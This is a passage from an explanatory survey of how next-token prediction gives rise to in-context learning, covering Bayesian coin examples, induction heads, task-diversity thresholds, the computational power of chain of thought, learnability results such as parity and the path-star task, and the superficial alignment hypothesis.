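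P(next toss is heads) = ∫ p⁸(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ p⁷(1 − p)³ dp = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

In general, after h heads in t tosses, the predicted probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2). This "add-one rule" contains no information about any particular coin, so everything specific to the coin comes from the sequence of tosses.

Now suppose that only two coins exist, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and that they are equally common. The first would produce a given sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails with probability 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, and the second with probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, which is 256 times higher. The predictor can therefore be 99.6 per cent sure that it has the 0.8 coin, and its best prediction is 0.996 × 0.8 + 0.004 × 0.2, or about 0.80. It learned both coins during training and uses the tosses only to tell which one it has. (These two probabilities are a small case of the belief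 states that Shai's team found inside transformers.)

The two cases differ only in their collection of coins. A predictor that ignored the earlier tosses could do no better than predicting 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit per toss. One that uses them can reduce its average loss toward about 0.72 bits per toss in either case. The loss therefore favors in-context learning whenever sequences differ in ways that their earlier tokens reveal.

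The two predictors behave very differently with an unfamiliar coin. Suppose its bias is 0.6 and it lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses.

| Coins in training | Prediction after 7 heads in 10 | Prediction after 60 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally likely | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Only 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The add-one rule's estimate now matches the new coin's bias. The two-coin predictor now assigns almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin. If it keeps predicting 0.80, its expected loss is 1.12 bits per toss, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 0.5.

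Recognition is faster than estimation, though. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed a version of this problem with many possible outcomes instead of two. The number of tokens needed to identify one of D known sources grows only as the logarithm of D. Estimating an unknown source leaves an excess loss that shrinks as (K − 1)/(2t) after t tokens, where K is the number of outcomes and the loss uses natural logarithms.

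### The induction head

The add-one rule describes what a good predictor outputs, but not how a network could compute it. Researchers understand one mechanism for in-context learning in detail. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again.

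The circuit consists of two attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers. At the current position, a head produces a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every earlier position. It then copies information mostly from the positions whose keys match best. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token for simplicity, the circuit works like this:

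1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer (the induction head) produces a query for positions that came just after a "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

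The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a new random sequence, so it isn't a memorized table of common phrases. It needs two layers because the second head uses the output of the first. GPT-2 seems to contain a variant in which the earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position after it.

Copying doesn't always improve predictions. When Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, learning to copy made the models better at predicting the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

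The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. A larger difference means the model gains more from the extra context. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

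This timing could have another cause. For example, the models might be learning at that point to combine layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible. So Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by intervening. First, they changed the architecture so that the key at each position could include information from the previous token, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and models with more layers acquired it sooner. Second, they removed individual heads from trained models and found that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

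The evidence is weaker for ordinary transformers, which also have layers that process each position separately. Removing induction heads from small models of this kind reduced in-context learning, but interactions between these layers and the attention layers make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The team didn't run this test on its large models, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves.

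Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. When the model processed a translation, one attended to the matching earlier word in the other language. Another worked on lists with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Matching by meaning instead of by exact token would make the same circuit much more useful, but these are a few selected heads. Copying may also depend to some extent on nearly all the heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which copying began to suffer as soon as they removed the heads that seemed to contribute least to it.

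Newer models often do more than copy the nearest example. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 language models on prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the whole prompt implied another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the others preferred the answer implied by the whole prompt, and this preference was associated with higher accuracy. Copies saved earlier in training show that models began to prioritize the relevant tokens over conflicting examples long before their accuracy rose above chance.

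### What the training data must contain

In-context learning develops only from some kinds of sequences. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which properties of the training data produce it, using handwritten characters from 1,623 classes. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels. The test used characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so the model could work out the answer only from the examples in that sequence.

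Two properties of the data were necessary for in-context learning. The first was burstiness, meaning that an item tends to appear several times close together instead of being spread evenly. In the bursty sequences, the class of the ninth image had already appeared three times. The second was a large number of rare classes. As the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning improved and memorization got worse. Giving each class several possible labels, with only one used in any sequence, also strengthened in-context learning.

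Text has all of these properties. A surname may be very rare on the web but appear hundreds of times in one novel, and many words change meaning from one document to another. In most of the experiments, models that learned from context were poor at remembering labels, and vice versa. They did both well only when class frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, and even then they never memorized the rare classes.

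The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, failed to learn in context from the same data with the same number of parameters. But the data consisted of sequences of images and labels, and the models had to predict just the last label, so the results are only suggestive for text.

The data don't have to be text. Pretraining on cellular automata also makes a model infer a new rule from every sequence. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that models trained only on sequences from self-play improved on all six in-context tasks tested, including reversing a string and finding the largest of several numbers. Models trained on sequences from fixed grammars did well at recalling paired items but improved little on the other five tasks.

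### The task-diversity threshold

The coin example suggests that the number of different tasks in training should determine whether a model learns new tasks or only recognizes old ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is their weighted sum, w · x, plus some noise. The model predicts y for each new x, and its loss is the squared error.

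The team drew a fixed set of M tasks at random and used only those in training. Two ideal methods served as benchmarks. The first corresponds to the two-coin predictor. It assumes that the task must be one of the M from training and weights each of them by how well it fits the pairs so far. The second corresponds to the add-one rule. It is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting the weights from the pairs alone:

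ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the x values, y contains the answers, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The first method has the lowest possible training loss, and the second is the best for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually toward ridge regression. Most surprisingly, the effect of training longer on the same tasks reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, longer training made the model more like the first method, and above it, more like ridge regression, even though the first method would have given a lower training loss. Lack of exposure can't easily explain this, since at the standard training length the model saw each of 32,768 tasks almost 4,000 times.

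The threshold rose only moderately for harder problems, to about 2¹⁵ tasks with 16 weights and 2¹⁶ with 32. This is encouraging for language, because the number of possible tasks grows much faster than the threshold. But nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them, and Raventós and colleagues leave the question open.

### Why the ability can fade

Later work suggests the threshold may not be permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied regression, classification and a game of drawing balls from urns, which is the coin example with more than two outcomes. In all three, models trained on a moderate number of tasks first learned the general method and later replaced it with the memorized one. In the urn game, models drifted slowly toward memorization even when there were many tasks.

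They explain the order by a trade-off between loss and complexity:

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

N is the number of training steps, and α and γ are constants. The loss advantage is how much lower the memorized method's loss is on the training tasks. The complexity penalty depends on how much longer the memorized method's description is than the general method's, since it has to list every task. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing code and data for each method. Early in training, N is small, so the penalty outweighs the loss advantage and the model uses the general method. Later the loss advantage outweighs the penalty, and the model switches to the memorized method. More tasks make the list longer and the loss advantage smaller, so the switch happens much later, and with enough tasks it might never happen.

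Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to each type of problem and could then predict the models' outputs closely, even for training lengths and numbers of tasks they hadn't used in the fitting. They also found that models with wider layers had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more readily, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at learning in context.

Cagnetta and Christensen derived the timing without fitting any constants. With D sources, K possible tokens and N training documents of T tokens each, the best possible learner's loss is about DK/(2NT) higher than that of a predictor that already knows every source. A model can therefore specialize only once its training tokens greatly outnumber DK, which is roughly the number of values that describe all the sources. The amount of data it needs to learn the add-one rule doesn't depend on D, so with many sources it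 learns that general rule first. Small transformers followed this pattern. In a run with 512 sources and 32 tokens, the loss on a new source fell, then rose as the model specialized.

Two other accounts complicate the picture:

- *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds. Past the first, memorization takes longer than learning the general method, so the general method appears first. The second depends on the model's capacity. This may be why some experiments look like a race between the two methods and others like a lack of room to memorize.
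- Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the later method can be a hybrid, which uses both memorized information and the context. It shares parts of its circuitry with in-context learning. In their setup, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly without the slow growth of the hybrid that eventually replaced it.

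Large text models have kept their in-context learning, as these theories would predict if the web contains an enormous number of sources that each appear only briefly. But this prediction is an extrapolation from small models with a known list of tasks.

### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three general explanations of in-context learning. In 2021 Xie and colleagues described it as implicit Bayesian inference: a model learns a set of tasks or concepts in pretraining, with a probability for each, and uses the examples in a prompt to identify the right one. This predicts that a model will do well on tasks close to those in its training data and badly on very different ones. The explanation fits the two-coin predictor and the regression models trained on few tasks. It fails above the task-diversity threshold, where the models solved tasks outside the set they had learned.

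Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which assumptions we attribute to the model. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, but its set of tasks includes every possible one. If a network starts with a strong preference for simple methods, learning the general method can be the Bayesian choice, despite its higher training loss. This argument works for their experiments, where they could write down both methods and estimate each one's complexity. For a large text model, nobody can specify the set of tasks or their probabilities, so one could call almost any behavior Bayesian after the fact. Chedid (2026) similarly warns in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that mathematical guarantees for Bayesian in-context learning don't automatically carry over to general language models.

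The second explanation, which von Oswald and colleagues put forward in 2022, is that a transformer carries out gradient descent on the examples as it processes the prompt. Its own weights don't change. Instead, its activations play the part of a small temporary model. For linear regression the correspondence is easy to see. Start with weights of zero and take one gradient step on the squared error over the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with learning rate η. The new weights are η × Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

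η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the softmax function computes this kind of sum, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and the learning rate is 0.2. The step gives a weight of 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

If this is how transformers learn in context, additional layers should act like additional steps of gradient descent and improve the predictions in the same way. But the existence of suitable weights doesn't show that training finds them, and Raventós and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to test whether trained transformers match these constructions. It also doesn't explain why models trained on few tasks fail to learn the method. The explanation is harder to apply to large text models, because many prompts contain nothing to fit. For example,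 an instruction to translate a sentence contains no numerical errors for a gradient step to reduce, and most of what the model needs is already in its weights.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, describes how training produces in-context learning more than the mechanism behind it. Brown and colleagues described pretraining as an outer loop that changes the weights over many sequences, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within each sequence. Ortega and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a network with memory, trained to predict across many tasks, learns to approximate the Bayesian predictor for that mixture of tasks. Kirsch and colleagues showed in 2022 that in-context learning emerged in a simple classification problem as the training tasks became more diverse.

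This explanation predicts that the mixture of tasks matters more than the amount of data, and the regression experiments strongly support it. Below the threshold, more data without more tasks made the models worse at new tasks. But the explanation doesn't specify which algorithm the network will learn, and it's hard to apply to text, where tasks have no clear boundaries. Chan and colleagues place natural language between ordinary training data, where meanings are fixed, and the artificial data of meta-learning, where they change with every sequence.

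The three explanations could all be true, since a network could learn through meta-learning to approximate Bayesian predictions using something like gradient descent. Meta-learning is the best-supported explanation of where the ability comes from, because researchers have seen the ability appear and disappear as they changed the mixture of tasks. The mechanism in large models is much less certain and may vary with the kind of prompt.

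### How general the learning is

The "new tasks" in these experiments are often close to the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested their models on weights that hadn't come up in training, but every test was a linear regression problem with weights drawn from the same distribution as the training weights. A model that can do this has learned linear regression in general, but it hasn't learned to fit whatever function a user might present.

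*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tests how far in-context learning extends beyond the training tasks. The researchers trained 480 small transformers, varying the number of training tasks (from 4 to 2,048) and how different the tasks were, expressed as an angle from 15 to 180 degrees. Models trained on few tasks only memorized them. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new tasks within the training range but failed outside it. Only models trained on many widely differing tasks did well on distant ones, and this required an angle of about 120 degrees. Adding layers didn't change that threshold.

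GPT-3 had gaps of this sort despite its broad corpus. Even with examples in the prompt, it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence followed from another. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the model reads text in only one direction, since both tasks involve looking back and comparing two passages. These results from 2020 show that a model can fail to learn a task from examples in its prompt even when people find the task easy to describe, though they don't measure what current models can do.

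Longer prompts should help, with diminishing returns. For the add-one rule, ten times as many tokens reduce the excess loss to about a tenth, so most of the possible improvement comes early. Olsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in real text, where the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's position. Between the 50th and the 500th token, it fell by about the same amount for small and large models.

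Those passages were only 512 tokens long. Current models accept prompts hundreds of times longer than GPT-3's, long enough to hold a textbook or thousands of worked examples. The simple theories assume that every token comes from the same source and that the model uses all of them equally well. A long prompt may break both assumptions, since it can cover many subjects and the one relevant passage may be very far back.

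## What next-token predictors can compute and learn in principle

A language model spends the same fixed amount of computation on every token, which seems poorly suited to long calculations. If this were a real limit, it would be a reason to expect narrow abilities however broad the training text. The theoretical work on it covers three separate questions: whether some setting of a network's weights could do the task (expression), whether training would find those weights (learning), which it can fail to do even when they exist, and whether a given corpus contains what training needs.

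### What a transformer can compute at once

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in parallel, and each position can combine information from all the earlier ones. The layers run one after another, so a network with 48 layers does 48 rounds of this processing whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the length of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside this class.

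TC⁰ includes some problems that look sequential. One is computing the parity of a string of n bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A person would probably work through the string bit by bit, but two layers of gates are enough. The first layer has one gate for each number k from 1 to n, which checks whether at least k of the bits are ones. The second layer adds the outputs for odd k and subtracts those for even k. With five ones the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

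This shortcut works because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Suppose instead that someone hides a coin under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. The coin's final position depends on the order of the swaps, and no circuit of fixed depth can track it through arbitrarily long series of swaps unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. A transformer that answers immediately could still handle short series.

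### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on the number of rounds. If the model writes down the coin's position after every swap, each new token depends only on the last position and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps.

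| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Parity |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and possibly more | Finding the coin |
| About n² | Some problems on networks of links | Whether one web page leads to another |
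| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving a system of linear equations |

The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each generated token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to compute the machine's current position on the tape, then finds the last symbol written there. Simulating t steps therefore takes t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer for t tokens on an input of length n in time roughly proportional to t² + n², so a transformer that generates a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

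The construction needs idealized attention, a slightly unusual way of rescaling the activations, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

A true general-purpose computer also needs unlimited memory, whereas a model can read only a limited context. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) gets around this limit by having the model read a long string two symbols at a time. A simple program shows the model the first two symbols, adds the model's output to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. With the right 2,027 rules for pairs of symbols, this process can run any computer program. The team found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly,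 provided that it always chose the most likely token.

Networks with random weights can produce a similar result. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) trained only a codebook that translates symbols into inputs for such a network and translates its outputs back. Above a certain size, the networks followed all 1,857 rules of a universal system. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but adds no computational power. If so, universality can't explain GPT-3's breadth, because networks that have never processed any text are universal too.

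### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is easy to express but can be very hard to learn. In the usual version of the problem, the training data are random n-bit strings, each labeled with the parity of the bits at the same hidden subset of positions.

Each example in these data gives an equation about the hidden positions, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve for them by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations. But the loss gives gradient descent almost no guidance, because a rule that is wrong about a single position matches the true answer half the time, just like a rule that is wrong about most of them. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, cites results that variants of gradient descent can need on the order of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits.

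*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for any differentiable model that learns from gradients averaged over a finite set of examples. The result doesn't cover methods that compare examples with one another, such as Gaussian elimination.

Written steps make the problem easy. Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, and the string is 1 1 0 1. If the training data also list the running parity after each position, that list is 1, 1, 1, 0. The parity doesn't change at position 2 even though the bit there is 1, so position 2 can't be hidden. The model can learn about each position separately, and the loss falls a little with each one it gets right. For the simpler version in which every bit counts, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound on learning with intermediate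 steps and a much weaker one without them.

### Malach's theorem

Malach proved that the same approach works for any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, even with a very simple predictor. His linear predictors score each possible next token with a weighted sum of numbers representing the earlier tokens.

A linear predictor can't compute the parity of even two bits, x₁ and x₂, in one go. With one intermediate token it can:

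1. Write a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and a = 0 otherwise.
2. Answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If both bits are 1, a is 1 and the sum in the second step is 0, so the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, the sum and the answer are both 1.

Any calculation that takes a Turing machine T steps can be broken into simple threshold decisions like these, and the number of decisions grows only polynomially with T. If the training text writes out the result of every decision, each token is easy to predict from the earlier ones. The theorem is that for every efficiently computable function, there is a dataset of such strings from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn a close approximation.

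Malach's proof, however, relies on a dataset generated by a model that already computes the function, so somebody must know how to do the calculation and write out every step. He acknowledges that the difficulty of learning remains and that long enough chains of steps may be hard or impossible to get.

He defines length complexity as the smallest number of tokens, including the answer, that a given type of predictor must generate to compute every function in a given set. For parity on n bits, linear predictors need only about log n tokens. Generating fewer tokens can make learning harder. A predictor that takes the parity of k bits at a time needs about n/k tokens, but the computation needed to learn each step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

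Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that showed every step of long multiplication. On 1,000 new problems, the network got 96.9 per cent exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison favours the small network because it had a special token for each product of two digits and had trained on three-quarters of all possible problems. But the network also matched a fine-tuned transformer about nine times its size. Here the worked steps mattered more than the architecture, though a 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same data did much worse.

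### How much data the steps save

In Malach's analysis, the predictor at each position is a separate function, so the number of training examples grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Language models use the same weights at every position. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, took this into account. Let T be the length of the chain and d the VC dimension of the predictors, which is a standard measure of how flexible they are. Then the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows as follows:

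- at most in proportion to d × log T if the training data show the steps
- up to d × T if the data show only the answers.

For a chain of 1,000 steps, log₂ T is about 10, so the second requirement can be around a hundred times the first (ignoring constants). Joshi and colleagues prove that the second bound can't be improved much for some types of predictor. Showing the steps also helps with computation. If finding a predictor that fits single steps is feasible, so is finding one that fits whole chains, but this need not be true when only the answers are shown.

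*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) improves the first bound by removing its dependence on T. When the training data contains only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate, from no growth to linear growth. All these results assume that some predictor of the chosen type fits the data perfectly, which nobody can guarantee for text from the web.

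### Long-range structure from one-token predictions

Most text leaves out the intermediate steps behind it, so it matters what a low prediction loss guarantees on an ordinary corpus. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) asks whether a program, called a distinguisher, could tell a model's continuations from real ones. The distinguisher receives a passage from the corpus and the next k tokens, either real or generated, and outputs 0 or 1. A grammar checker or an algebra checker could be a distinguisher.

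They prove that minimizing the prediction loss can produce a model that no distinguisher below a chosen size can tell from the training distribution by more than a small margin. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a distinguisher flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, and call the difference in frequency α.
2. A better model would give less probability to the continuations that the distinguisher flags. This lowers the average loss by at least α²/(4k).
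3. A slightly larger network has room to include the distinguisher, so the best network of that size must have a loss at least that much lower.
4. If the best slightly larger network is in fact hardly any better, no such distinguisher exists.

The loss can't fall forever, so networks of most sizes pass the last test. Nobody has to know what the distinguisher checks. The network's size depends on k but not on the document's length.

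The theorem, however, applies to recurrent networks, not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of that size, which gradient descent may not do. The guarantee covers only distinguishers of limited size and running time that examine k tokens at a time.

The most serious limitation is the model's own running time, because the improved model in step 2 has to consider every possible continuation of k tokens. For k = 10 and a margin of 0.1, the bound on the running time has roughly 4,000 digits, ignoring constants. This is also why the theorem is consistent with the difficulty of factoring large numbers, an example used by both Yudkowsky and Cao and Vempala. A small program can check factors by multiplying them, so the ideal model has to get them right, but the theorem's time bound is large enough for it to try every possibility. The result is therefore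 mainly about what models can express and what the lowest loss implies.

### A task that training fails to teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task on which next-token training fails. Several paths lead out from a central starting point. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of all the links, and has to write out the path to the goal.

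For example, suppose the links are 9→5, 2→8, 4→7, 5→1, 4→9 and 7→2, the start is 4, and the goal is 1. The answer is 4, 9, 5, 1. The only choice is whether to go from 4 to 7 or to 9. Working backwards from the goal makes this choice easy, because 1 follows only 5, 5 follows only 9, and 9 follows only 4.

During training, the input always contains the true earlier tokens (teacher forcing), so the model already has 9 when it predicts 5 and only needs to find the link that starts with 9. Every later node is just as easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first choice still contributes much to the loss. That choice depends on a series of backward lookups, and an error in any one makes the answer no better than a guess, so training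 faces much the same difficulty as with parity.

They trained transformers and a newer kind of recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 of these graphs. All the models eventually fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two paths and a fifth with five. A pretrained GPT-2 also failed. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first node, and most models followed its path to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

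The models failed to learn the solution, although the training data contained the necessary information. The network could express the solution, since the same models learned the task easily when the data listed each path in reverse, from goal to start.

Another remedy is "teacherless" training, in which the researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens in the input with copies of one meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of links. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first. In most cases, though, the model couldn't fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent.

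Later methods keep ordinary next-token prediction and add a second objective. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe multi-token prediction, in which several outputs of a shared network each predict a different future token. They list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, among the systems that use it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that a small transformer trained this way succeeds on star graphs by working from the end node, which again makes the problem easier. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on every star graph tested. In the same study, several multi-token methods made next-token prediction worse.

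It is unclear how often this failure occurs in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve plots from the backstory already on the page without learning to plan the backstory in advance, but they didn't test this. Next-token training does produce some lookahead. Wyatt and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which probes of a model's middle layers could predict two or three tokens ahead. The path-star result doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, which requires the intermediate steps to come before the answer. In the path-star task, those steps are the reversed path, which never appears before the first choice in the ordinary training data.

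### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a better-known objection in 2023, arguing that models which generate one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being an error, n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that probability is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000.

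The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent of one another and permanent. It also treats every departure from one particular text as an error, although most essays and proofs can continue in many acceptable ways.

Whether errors are permanent matters most. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step but, once wrong, corrects the mistake with probability 0.2 at each later step. In the long run it is on the right track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time, and this share does not fall as the output gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a formal version of the pessimistic argument, but it assumes that adding tokens to two different sequences never brings them closer together, which rules out repair. That assumption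 is reasonable for an answer that has to be right first time, but much less so for a chain of thought, in which a model can write that an earlier line was wrong and redo it.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether errors are equally likely at every token. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and suggest that nearly all the risk lies in tokens like these. If 9 tokens in 100 are risky and each has a 1 per cent chance of error, the probability of no errors is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. But if the share stays at 9 per cent, the probability still falls exponentially, though more slowly, to about 0.0001 after 10,000 tokens. To avoid this, they assume that longer texts have proportionally fewer risky tokens. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this, so their reply is much weaker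 than the one about repair.

Errors aren't independent, either, but this doesn't always help, because one mistake can make others more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of a result more accurately when their input contained the correct earlier digits.

Bachmann and Nagarajan reply differently. They argue that the formula describes how a model may fail to carry out a plan, and assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. If it has, a separate program could check the output, go back and try again. But on path-star graphs the model goes wrong at the first choice, before errors can accumulate, and checking can't recover a plan the model never learned.

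*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster, Block and Misra that, under suitable conditions, a model trained with the logarithmic loss to imitate a sequence of decisions can reach a given accuracy with a number of examples that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Long outputs are still harder in practice, but next-token prediction alone doesn't imply that accuracy must fall exponentially with length.

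### Data that show the steps

These theorems show that a model choosing one token at a time isn't confined to simple functions if it can write enough steps, and that the prediction loss can teach any efficient calculation whose working appears in the text. But they don't show that any particular corpus contains the working. People often publish a result without explaining how they reached it, or state a conclusion before justifying it, which is the wrong order for a model that reads from left to right. Textbooks and worked solutions more often show the steps in order. Developers can also supply missing steps in post-training, for example by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that reach correct answers.

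The theorems also don't predict that a next-token predictor will have a broad range of abilities. Malach's multiplication network was trained only on worked multiplications, and it could only multiply. His theorem shows that a suitable dataset exists for each function separately, so a predictor with many abilities needs a corpus with examples of them all, or at least of enough of them for the skills to carry over to the rest.

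## How much ability is already in the base model

GPT-3 had no post-training when OpenAI tested it, so its abilities came from next-token prediction alone. The strongest current systems have all had heavy post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They are much better evidence for what prediction can produce if this later training mostly brought out abilities that the base models already had than if it created most of those abilities.

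### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches it which format to use when responding to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

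"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the team wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, roughly 1/400,000 of GPT-3's training text. The training used the ordinary prediction loss and no reinforcement learning, so it was more next-token prediction on different text.

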